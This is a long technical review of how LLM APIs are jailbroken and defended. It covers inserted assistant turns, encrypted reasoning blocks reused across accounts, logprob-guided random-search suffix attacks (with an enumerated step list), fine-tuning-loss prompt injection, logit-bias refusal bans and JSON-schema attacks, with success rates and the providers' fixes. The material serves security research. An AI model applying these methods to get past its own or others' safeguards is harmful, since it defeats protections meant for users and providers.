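A model that recognised invented turns could disregard them. Pola had sometimes seen Claude object that someone was faking its earlier compliance. To measure how often models can recognise inserted text, Wang and colleagues asked them, after the reply, whether someone else had written any of the assistant's text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on how the text was inserted, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. Detection was highest for text presented as the model's reasoning, and rose to 95% for such text with the most explicit prompting.

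An attacker will not ask that question, so models' unprompted behavior matters more for security. Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ever did. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned an invented turn in which the assistant boasted about committing fraud, and refused to continue.

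Such a reply doesn't prove that the model recognised the text as foreign, because it could be reacting to the harmful content. Nguyen and colleagues found evidence for a reaction to content in ten open models. They prefilled harmful answers, let the models finish them and then asked whether each answer was intentional or accidental. Where the prefill had changed the model's behaviour, the models called the answer intentional 25.3% of the time on average. When the researchers edited the weights of six models to suppress refusal, those models called prefilled and natural answers intentional at nearly the same rate. Much of the apparent recognition therefore depended on the mechanism behind refusal.

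The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Three of the Qwen models often called a prefilled answer an accident, but when asked whether anyone had tampered with it, they almost always said no. Training models to answer the first question correctly did not improve their answers to the second, and it made most of them more vulnerable to prefill.

Some models keep usable information about what they would have written. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B can identify a prefilled answer by detecting a mismatch between the text and the topic it had planned to write about. When the researchers replaced the stored plan with one that matched the prefill, the model stopped flagging the answer.

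Yet an edit may affect a model internally without the model mentioning it in its reply. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were writing. In all 19, the tokens that followed became harder for the model to predict, but fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that someone had substituted a word. Models that remarked on the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

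Models also struggle to spot edits to their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four open models on science and mathematics problems. Even when warned that their reasoning might have been edited, the models usually detected changes only slightly better than chance, and often no better than chance when the second half had been removed. They more easily detected a single inserted step unrelated to the problem. Providers therefore can't rely on the model to protect its reasoning from edits, and the closed APIs that return reasoning to the caller use cryptography instead.

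### Why Claude's reasoning is encrypted and signed

If an API keeps no memory between requests, it has to return a model's reasoning to the caller in some form so that the model can build on it in later turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 4 models return a summary, with the full text encrypted in a field called the signature. The reasoning and its signature form a thinking block, which the caller sends back with the next request.

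*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes the protection as authenticated encryption. Encryption keeps the caller from reading the reasoning. An authentication code, which only the provider can compute, reveals any change to the encrypted text. The provider can then accept the reasoning back from the caller without storing a copy or letting the caller rewrite it.

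Providers hide the reasoning text mainly to guard against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A student model can learn more from the full reasoning than from the final answer alone, because the reasoning also shows how to break the problem down and work through it. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) cites reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of distillation or extraction attempts.

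Early protections did not tie an encrypted reasoning block to its original conversation. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones in other conversations, even from other accounts. In one test, he used a made-up conversation about a social security number to get a block from GPT-5.5. When he sent that block from a different account, the reply contained the number. Green inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all customers.

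Panfilov and colleagues used this to read hidden reasoning. They moved blocks from a strong model to a weaker one from the same provider, because it was easier to get the weaker model to write out the contents. They couldn't compare the results with the originals, but the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the API had billed. They also decoded 315,320 blocks from conversations that people had published online and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials. After they reported the flaw, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made changes that stopped the attack.

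Portable blocks also help with jailbreaks. A caller can take agreeable reasoning that the model produced in a harmless conversation and insert it into a harmful one. The block passes the authentication check because nobody has altered it.

### How preserved thinking checks the conversation

Panfilov and colleagues proposed tying each block to its context by including the earlier conversation in the authentication code:

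code = MAC(key, block, hash(system prompt, earlier messages))

MAC stands for message authentication code. The hash reduces the conversation to a short fingerprint, which changes if even one character is edited. The old code then no longer matches, so the provider can reject the block.

Anthropic introduced a check with this effect in 2026. According to its *Preserved thinking* documentation, when a caller sends a block back, the API compares the system prompt, the tools (functions the caller lets Claude use) and every message before the block with the ones that produced it. If anything differs, the API returns an error. Callers can choose to have the API drop the block instead, and Claude then answers without that part of its earlier reasoning.

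Suppose a conversation contains two questions, and Claude produced thinking block A for the first and block B for the second. If the caller changes the first question, both blocks fail the check. If the caller changes only the second question, A passes and B fails. Adding a third question affects neither block, because it comes after both.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* announcement gives distillation as the reason. By editing the conversation before a block, a user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it, and Anthropic describes campaigns that do this with thousands of fake accounts. It began with new accounts because most of the abuse it sees comes from them. The announcement sets out this coverage:

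| Model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts | Block works only in its own or a linked account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Checked | Checked | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Checked | Checked | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Checked | Not checked | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Checked | Not checked | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Checked | Not checked | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Checked | Not checked | Yes |

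The check took effect for every account on the two 5.2 models when they launched on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A third restriction applies when a conversation changes models. If it moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the API drops Fable's blocks, which prevents a stronger model's blocks from reaching a weaker one. Blocks that fail because of the model or the account never cause an error.

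The check makes some legitimate edits harder. Programs that run long tasks often replace old messages with a summary to save space, which now invalidates the thinking blocks that follow. A customer who deletes a password from the history must also delete every later thinking block, since the encrypted reasoning may repeat the password. Anthropic offers a tool for summarising old turns and warns that dropping thinking blocks can make Claude produce many more tokens.

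Preserved thinking does not stop invented turns, because it checks thinking blocks and an invented assistant message doesn't need one. Anthropic's instructions allow a conversation to include replies from another company's model. The caller adds them at the end as ordinary text, and Claude's earlier thinking blocks stay valid. A caller could add an invented reply in the same way. The Context Compliance Attack needs only an invented reply that contains an offer and a user message that accepts it.

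Russinovich and Salem had proposed a broader defence, in which the provider signs the whole conversation history and rejects any message it did not produce. That would block invented turns, but it would also prevent customers from moving a conversation between providers or giving the model sample replies in the assistant role.

### OpenAI's hidden reasoning and stored conversations

OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning blocks through its API. Panfilov and colleagues found that in July 2026 the GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from every earlier GPT generation tested. Most Anthropic models could read one another's blocks, but no other Anthropic model tested could read those of Claude Fable 5, the company's strongest model.

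Russinovich and Salem's other proposed defence is to keep the conversation on the provider's servers. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot do this, and Microsoft reports that the Context Compliance Attack does not work on them. Users of these apps can only add a message at the end and cannot write the assistant's replies.

API customers have more control over the conversation. Green describes several situations in which the caller's program still supplies the conversation history, for instance when a customer doesn't want the provider to retain any data. An attacker can choose to do the same, so storing conversations on the server protects an API only if the provider requires it. The attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3-mini and o1 when the caller supplied the history.

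On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released a test version of message threads, an option that stores the conversation on its servers so that each later request contains only the new messages. Anthropic presents it as a way to send smaller requests and get faster replies. Customers can still send the full history themselves.

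## Log-probabilities as a signal for finding jailbreaks

An attacker can write a program that changes a prompt slightly, uses logprobs to check whether an agreeable reply has become more likely, and repeats this thousands of times until the model complies. Reading logprobs once does nothing to weaken a refusal, because they don't let a caller put words into the model's side of the conversation as prefill and invented turns do.

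### What a small change reveals

In the running example, "Sorry" has a probability of 93.6% and "Sure" has 4.7%. Suppose someone adds a few tokens to the end of the request, and this raises the logit of "Sure" from 1 to 1.2. At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the reply opens with "Sorry" before and after the change, so an attacker who sees only the text can't tell whether the change helped or hurt. But the logprob of "Sure" rises from −3.066 to −2.876.

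At the normal temperature, the attacker can learn something from the text alone, because "Sure" now opens 5.6% of replies instead of 4.7%. But the attacker would need about 4,100 replies to each version of the prompt before that difference reached twice its standard error. With logprobs, the attacker can measure the difference with one request per version.

Someone who holds the weights can also use gradients to choose which changes to try. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a suffix, a string of extra tokens, to the request and tries to minimise a loss:

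loss = −ln P(target reply | request and suffix)

The target sentence agrees to the request and restates it. GCG tests a random sample of the token swaps that the gradients rank highest, keeps the best one and repeats the process. It elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from the open model Vicuna.

An attacker with logprobs but no gradients has to pick swaps at random and test them. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu et al., 2024) tested an improved version of GCG on Llama 2 7B for 1,000 steps. It succeeded on 94% of requests with gradients and 78% with randomly chosen swaps, while the original GCG, with gradients, reached 56%. Most of the benefit therefore came from measuring the loss after each swap, which an API with logprobs also allows.

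### Random search on a single logprob

Andriushchenko and colleagues, who ran the 2024 prefill attack on Claude, used random search on models that return logprobs. They again started from their prompt template and then searched for a suffix:

1. Add a suffix of 25 tokens to the request.
2. Change a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix.
3. Send the prompt and read the logprob of "Sure" as the first token of the reply.
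4. Keep the change if the logprob has risen, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat for up to 10,000 steps. If that fails, restart, up to 10 times.

Imagine a model that refuses to share a pancake recipe. With made-up numbers, the first two steps could look like this:

| Step | Tokens changed | Logprob of "Sure" | Probability | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | None | −3.07 | 4.6% | |
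| 1 | 8 and 9 | −2.88 | 5.6% | Keep |
| 2 | 17 to 19 | −3.31 | 3.7% | Undo |

Step 3 starts again from the suffix that scored −2.88. If every accepted change raised the score as much as the first, 13 of them would bring "Sure" to a probability of about 50%. Most changes do not help, so the search can take thousands of steps.

Zou and colleagues warned against targeting only the first token, because a suffix can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead. The template probably reduces this risk, since it also specifies the sentence that should follow. Targeting "exactly" or "certainly" instead of "Sure" did not improve the results.

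The success of random search depends heavily on the starting suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues start the search with a suffix that already worked on an easier request, which they call self-transfer. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 0% with the template alone, 50% with random search added, and 100% with self-transfer as well. On Llama 3 8B, random search raised the rate from 0% to 100% without self-transfer.

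Random search can perform poorly when the prompt template doesn't suit the model. On R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG, the usual template with random search and self-transfer reached a success rate of only 12%. A different template, containing an example of the unwanted behaviour, reached 90% without any search, and random search raised this to 100%. With this template, the researchers maximised the probability of "Step" instead of "Sure".

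### How much the search added on GPT models

OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the 20 most likely first tokens, so the template had to bring "Sure" into the top 20 before the search could use its logprob. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this easy in most cases. They used the same 50 requests and GPT-4 judge as for Claude.

| Model | Template | Template alone | With random search and self-transfer |
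| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Standard | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Standard | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 0% | Little improvement from random search |
| GPT-4o | Custom | 72% | 100% |

Logprobs contributed nothing to the result on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They account for at most 68 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo and 28 on GPT-4o. The true contribution may be smaller because a search also sends many more prompts, some of which could succeed by luck. Measuring it would require a control run that makes the same number of changes but keeps or discards them at random. The paper reports no such run for the GPT models.

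On GPT-4o, the search depended heavily on the template. Rewriting the template by hand raised the success rate from 0% to 72%, while searching from the standard template achieved very little, so an attacker with logprobs still had to write a prompt that came close to working before starting the search.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, reran the method on GPT-4.1 mini, and it raised the success rate from 28% to 56%. They suspect it didn't do better because pushing the model towards an agreeable opening sets off its defences. The smaller budget could be another reason, since they allowed only 200 queries, compared with 10,000 steps in the original. The search is also harder to apply to models that reason before they answer.

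### Why identical requests return different logprobs

Random search compares logprobs, so it works best if the same prompt always gives the same logprobs, which OpenAI's API did not ensure. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that determines the random draws), and the logprob of the first token still varied. The problem persisted in later models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the logprob of each token fluctuated around an average.

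Temperature does not affect this variation, which arises earlier, when the model computes the logits. Servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round their results, the sum depends slightly on that order. According to a paper from Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), the main cause of the variation is that server load, and hence batch size, varies. Chauvin and colleagues add that successive requests may also run on different processors.

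Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, measured the effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They scored one prompt 1,000 times by the total logprob of an eight-token reply, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.068. With normally distributed noise of this size, a change that raises the true score by 0.19, as in step 1 above, would appear to lower it in about 2.5% of comparisons. A change that raises it by only 0.02 would appear to lower it in 42%. So the search can still find large improvements but misses many small ones.

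If a reading is too high by chance, the algorithm stores it as the score to beat and then rejects real improvements. Averaging several readings reduces the noise but multiplies the number of requests. Hayase and colleagues didn't do this, because the scores of the best and worst prompts under consideration usually differed by at least 3. When they sent their successful prompts again, about 90% still worked.

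According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This might suggest that a search has little noise to contend with at the start, when "Sure" is very unlikely. On the log scale the opposite holds. If noise shifts a token's logit by a small amount δ, its probability p and its logprob change by approximately

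change in p = p · (1 − p) · δ

change in ln p = (1 − p) · δ

For δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.025 and a probability of 0.01 by only 0.001, but the logprob changes by 0.05 in the first case and 0.099 in the second. The same amount of logit noise therefore disturbs the search most while the agreeable token is still unlikely.

Customers can also use averaged logprobs defensively, to detect whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. Chauvin and colleagues did this by comparing the averages of ten one-token replies. In tests on open models, their method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared with \$146 and \$332 for two methods that compare the text of replies.

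### Two attacks that worked around the top-five limit

In early 2024, OpenAI's chat API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and "Sure" was often not among them. Sitawarin's and Hayase's groups each got around this by adding a logit bias, which at the time could push any chosen token into the top five. They then corrected the returned log-probability for the bias.

This made it possible to score a whole target sentence, but Sitawarin and colleagues needed two requests per target token. With 18 tokens in an average target and 32 candidate suffixes per step, a limit of 25,000 requests would have allowed only 21 steps. Their attack, PAL, saved requests by dropping a candidate as soon as the model's reply departed from the target sentence. It also used an open model, Vicuna 7B, as a stand-in for OpenAI's model. PAL computed gradients on Vicuna, generated 128 candidates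 and sent only the best 32 to OpenAI.

PAL succeeded on 84% of 50 AdvBench requests against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at an average cost of \$0.40 per success, and on 74% against the November 2023 version, at \$0.88 per success. Two of the researchers labelled each reply by hand and counted only those that would help an attacker, which makes the figures more trustworthy than most from an automatic judge.

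Only 6 of the 37 successes on the November version repeated the target sentence word for word. In the others, the model complied in different words, for example by starting directly with a title. The logprob of a fixed sentence therefore only roughly measures how close a model is to complying. A search can also take more queries than necessary to attack a weak model. Andriushchenko's template alone scored 100% on the same version, though with GPT-4 as the judge.

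Hayase and colleagues took on the harder task of making GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct write an exact harmful string chosen in advance. Exact wording matters when another program acts on the output, as when a model sends commands to a plugin. Their search kept a list of the 128 best prompts found so far and repeatedly tried changes to the best of them, using the open model Mistral 7B to preselect candidates. The search succeeded for 79.6% of 574 strings at a cost of at most 10 cents each, and for 86.0% at up to 20 cents each.

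Some of this success came from the starting prompt, which repeated the target string. For 28% of the strings, the model continued the repetition before any search had begun. When the search started from random tokens instead, it succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. With a 20-token prompt, the attack produced 97.9% of the strings that were no longer than the prompt, but far fewer of the longer ones.

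The same group showed that other scores can replace logprobs. OpenAI's moderation service, which developers use to filter text, returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content. The researchers minimised the sum of these scores to find a 20-token suffix that kept the service from flagging 99.2% of 554 further strings. The service had missed about a third of the full collection without a suffix, so the suffix accounts for only part of the 99.2%.

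OpenAI closed these routes one at a time. Around September 2023, it stopped returning logprobs for tokens in the prompt, which had let a caller score a complete target in one request. In March 2024, it changed logit bias so that it no longer affects the returned logprobs. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider both attacks ineffective since then, but Hayase and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that a much more expensive version remained possible. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes the same workaround, which finds a hidden logprob by trying different biases. Random search on "Sure" needed neither feature, because it uses the logprob of a token already in the returned list.

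### Transfer and repeated sampling

Many APIs don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects callers to models from more than 60 providers. The GPT-4.1 models and all available xAI models returned them, but Claude's API does not.

Attackers can instead search for a suffix on a different model and reuse it. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues found on small open models succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% of requests to Claude. Vicuna, one of these open models, was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which may explain why its suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models. By 2024, suffixes found on GPT-4 worked on most Claude models when combined with Andriushchenko's template.

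Prompts optimised on one model transfer much less well to another when the attacker wants an exact string. In a test by Hayase and colleagues, prompts optimised only on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna never produced the desired string on the 7-billion version. When the search could also query the smaller model, it succeeded 38.8% of the time.

Another option is to send many random variations of a request and hope that one works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the success rate (ASR) after N tries roughly follows a power law:

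−ln(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

With illustrative values of a = 3 and b = 0.5, the rate would be 5% after one try, 74% after 100 and 97% after 10,000. In practice, the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones need more and more tries, so the rate climbs much more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance of success on each try.

Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on how well such a curve predicts results. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and suggests that a faster rise reported at large N may be due to small test sets. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the requests fell into distinct groups. Some succeeded on nearly every try, others rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 tries.

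Suppose 40% of requests succeed 90% of the time and 60% succeed 0.1% of the time. The average success rate is then 36% for one try and only 46% within 100 tries. If every request had a 36% chance per try, practically all of them would succeed within 100 tries. Repeated sampling doesn't change the odds of each try, but a search guided by logprobs can improve them from one step to the next. Logprobs should therefore help most with requests that almost never succeed by chance.

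### The loss reported by a fine-tuning service

Several providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. The service reports a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired answers. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this loss in place of logprobs on Google's Gemini models. They submitted candidate prompts as training examples, with the reply they wanted as the answer, and set the learning rate so low that training barely changed the model. The reported loss therefore measured how likely the original model was to give that reply.

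In a harmless test, the researchers asked the model to repeat "quick brown fox". The loss was 16.1 when the training example gave the correct answer, 41.7 when the first word of the answer was wrong, and 75.7 when the whole answer was wrong. The service returned the losses in shuffled order, but it shuffled them the same way for every training set of a given size, so the researchers could work out the order from examples like these.

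The goal was prompt injection, not a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model processes for someone else, such as a web page a user wants summarised. The researchers took 40 existing injections and searched for tokens to place before and after each one. They also ran a control missing from the GPT experiments, giving the search random numbers instead of losses.

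| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with the reported loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

On both models, the loss added about 21 percentage points. Random changes and extra tries, with the best result kept for each injection, added another 16 to 19. If something similar is true of random search on GPT-4 Turbo, a good part of its 68-point gain would have come without logprobs. The tasks and models differ too much to say how large that part was.

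The attack needed 90 fine-tuning jobs per injection, which took 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The experiments cost less than \$10 in total. Prompts found on 1.5 Flash also worked 89% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but prompts from the random control worked 85.5% of the time, so the loss contributed almost nothing on that model.

Google restricted the service in April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate, so training now changes the model noticeably, and required at least four examples per batch, so a reported loss no longer corresponds to a single prompt. OpenAI had already raised its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, though it still allowed batches of one. Labunets and colleagues point out that such limits also affect honest customers, because low learning rates can make training more stable.

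### Feedback from text alone

An attacker can get a usable signal from a model's text by asking for one. In a test with pictures of dogs, Zhang and colleagues first had an open model rate its confidence from 1 to 100. Almost all its answers were 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to reveal a small improvement. Asking it which of two inputs was closer to the goal worked much better. On average, its choices matched the difference in its logits, and it chose the worse input mainly when the two were nearly equal.

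The researchers therefore ran a random search in which the target model itself compared the old suffix with the new one. They used the same 50 requests as Andriushchenko's group and started from that group's templates.

| Model | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with comparisons | Average queries for comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
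| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

The comparisons did at least as well as logprobs wherever both were available. But a search can make little step-by-step progress in an average of five or six queries, so much of the gain on the GPT models may come from trying a few random suffixes. A control with random choices, like the one for Gemini, would settle this. The success rates also depend on the judges, which were two small models. With these judges, the template alone had a 54% success rate on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 28% with the GPT-4 judge.

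A provider can train its models not to give this kind of feedback. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, so the search had no feedback to use. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attack much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the experiment doesn't show whether it gave poorer comparisons or was harder to jailbreak.

Even a yes-or-no answer can guide a search if the attacker chooses the test cases well. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter, knowing only whether each attempt had been flagged. The search produced many flagged attempts, and the researchers recommend that providers look for patterns across requests instead of judging each one separately.

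## Logit bias and output schemas: forcing and banning tokens

Random search makes "Sure" more likely by changing the prompt over thousands of requests. Logit bias raises the token's probability directly. According to OpenAI, the software adds a number chosen by the caller to the model's logits before sampling a token.

### The arithmetic of a bias

In the running example, "Sure" has a logit of 1. A bias of 5 raises it to 6, and exp(6) is 403.4, so the probability of "Sure" becomes 403.4 / (54.6 + 403.4 + 1.0), or 0.879. A bias b always multiplies a token's odds by the same factor:

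odds after = odds before · exp(b)

For b = 5, the factor is about 148. The last column below reuses the chances of complying from the prefill example: 1% after "Sorry", 80% after "Sure" and 90% after "Step".

| Bias | Sorry | Sure | Step | Chance of complying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 6% |
| +5 on "Sure" | 0.119 | 0.879 | 0.002 | 71% |
| −100 on "Sorry" | 0.000 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 83% |

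Banning "Sorry" works so well here only because the example contains no other refusal. Suppose the model can also open with "Unfortunately", which has a logit of 3, and that it complies in 1% of the replies that open this way. After the ban on "Sorry", 84% of replies open with "Unfortunately", and the overall chance of complying is only 14%.

At the time of the 2024 studies, OpenAI let callers bias up to 300 tokens per request, which is enough for a long list of refusal words but only a tiny part of the vocabulary. Bias values still range from −100 to 100, but OpenAI's current help page states no maximum number of tokens.

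Logit bias may have had no effect on some models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all*, a developer asked whether a carrot is a fruit, with a bias of 100 on "Yes" and −100 on "No". The model answered "No", although a working bias of 100 should have made it write "Yes" repeatedly. The developer got the same result on GPT-4 and several versions of GPT-4o, but this is one user's report.

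### What a ban on refusal words misses

A bias applies to tokens, and most words can be written using different tokens. OpenAI warns that a banned word can come back with different capitalisation or split into smaller tokens. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* gives an example where GPT-3 names the capital of France. With a bias of −1 on " Paris", that token was still the most likely, just ahead of " par". With a bias of −10, the model answered " paris".

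The bias also applies at every position in the reply, so banning a token to prevent refusals removes it from the rest of the text too. On Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened most refusals and almost no compliant answers, which makes it a plausible token to ban. Losing the word would do little harm to a recipe but a lot to first-person writing such as a personal letter.

A positive bias applies at every position, so it can also insert the token where it doesn't belong. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.0001 at each position after the first. Without a bias, a 200-token reply contains a stray "Sure" about 2% of the time. With a bias of 5, the probability at each position rises to 0.0146, and about 95% of replies contain at least one. The model then continues from text that includes the stray token.

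A caller could avoid this by stopping after one token and requesting the rest without a bias, but continuing the text requires prefill or a raw completion endpoint. A caller who has either can write "Sure" directly, without the bias.

There is little published evidence on jailbreaking hosted GPT models with logit bias. The groups led by Sitawarin, Hayase and Carlini used logit bias on OpenAI's models to measure hidden probabilities, not to steer replies. The closest evidence comes from an attack that forces tokens at a few chosen points.

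### Forcing tokens where a refusal begins

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs*, built a program called LINT, which works as follows:

1. The model answers the request, and LINT finds the sentence where the answer turns into a refusal or drifts to something harmless.
2. LINT deletes the text from that sentence on and reads the most likely tokens for the start of a new sentence, up to 1,000 of them.
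3. The model writes one candidate sentence from each token.
4. A separate language model picks the candidate that most strongly implies the speaker is answering the request.
5. The model continues from that sentence, and LINT repeats the process if another refusal appears.

LINT succeeded 92% of the time in one run and 98% within five runs, across five general-purpose open-weight models and 50 harmful questions. At least two researchers checked each answer by hand, so these figures are more reliable than most. LINT intervened only 2.4 to 3.0 times per answer on average, and the models then continued for 74 to 90 tokens without further forcing. This fits the finding that safety training acts mostly on the start of a reply, although the need for a second or third intervention shows that it also has some effect later.

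Zhang, Shen and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the attack. The full method succeeded on 47 of 50 questions in one run, while forcing only the opening succeeded on 26. Replacing the ranking in step 4 with a filter that removed sentences containing refusal words succeeded on 14. Such a filter can miss refusals that contain no typical refusal word, such as "Pancakes are best left to a professional" in response to a request for a pancake recipe. It also discards useful sentences, because "I'm sorry" can be part of a requested letter of apology.

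The results on OpenAI's models are weaker evidence. The API returned only the five most likely tokens, so LINT had at most five candidates at each point. It succeeded on 76% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 46% with text-davinci-003, and adding an agreeable opening raised the rate for text-davinci-003 to 92%. With the same five-token limit, it succeeded on only 8% with Llama 2 70B. The two OpenAI models may have been easier to attack, and the paper doesn't report a success rate for asking them the plain questions.

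The paper also doesn't specify which API option forced the tokens. OpenAI served both models through its raw completion endpoint, where an attacker using LINT could have inserted the chosen words directly into the text. The hosted results therefore don't show what logit bias can do on a chat model.

### Structured outputs as a ban that changes at every step

Logit bias can't change during a reply, but structured outputs can. The caller describes a format, usually as a JSON schema, which lists the fields of a JSON object and the values each field may hold. The provider's software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for valid text. At each step it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply and excludes all the others. This is called constrained decoding. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the probability of an allowed token v becomes

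P(v) / Σ P(u), summed over all u in A

and the probability of every other token becomes zero. The effect is the same as a bias of minus infinity on all excluded tokens, with a new list of exclusions after each token. If a grammar allowed only "Step" as the first token in the running example, its probability would rise from 0.017 to 1.

Most schemas still leave room for a refusal. Suppose a schema requires a city and a temperature. The reply has to begin with a brace and a field name, so it can't open with "Sorry". But the city field can hold any text, so the model could write "Sorry, I can't help with that" there.

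A schema can also fix the text of a field by allowing only one value. For example, the first field might have to contain "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", while the second is a free list of steps. Only tokens that continue the required sentence are valid in the first field, so the model writes the whole sentence regardless of its own probabilities. It then writes the steps as if the caller had prefilled that sentence. Unlike prefill, a schema can also place fixed text between free fields, in the middle of the reply.

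### Attacks that put the request in the schema

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks that exploit this. EnumAttack puts the harmful request and an agreeable opening into the schema as fixed strings, while the prompt asks only for something harmless. According to the paper, Aman Priyanshu had described this weakness in OpenAI's structured outputs in 2024.

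DictAttack splits a request between the output schema and the prompt so that neither contains all of it. The schema lists words, each with a short code, and the prompt gives the codes in order. In a harmless version, the schema would pair "a1" with "pancake" and "b1" with "recipe", and the prompt would ask the model to combine a1 and b1 and answer the resulting request.

The table shows success rates on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4o. The filter is Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful text, which checks the schema before the target model receives it.

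| Model | Plain request | EnumAttack | EnumAttack with filter | DictAttack | DictAttack with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% | 3.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.1% | 99.0% | 3.4% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 95.8% | 3.3% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given | Not given | Not given | 99.2% | 97.5% |

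EnumAttack shows more clearly that fixed strings can replace a prefill. It succeeded on nearly every request to GPT-4o, whose API doesn't let callers prefill a reply. On Llama-3.1-8B, it worked about equally well with two serving programs and two grammar libraries, so it doesn't depend on a bug in any one of them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues looked at how the attack changes token probabilities in the open model Phi-3.5-MoE. The model refused direct requests almost every time. Asking for JSON cut the probability of a refusal roughly in half. EnumAttack removed direct refusals, but other safe continuations stayed likely until the researchers added a system prompt. In a stronger version, they took harmful text from a less resistant model and fixed it in the schema, and the five most likely continuations then all complied. Longer fixed text seems to work by giving the model more to continue, as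 a complete answer in an invented history does.

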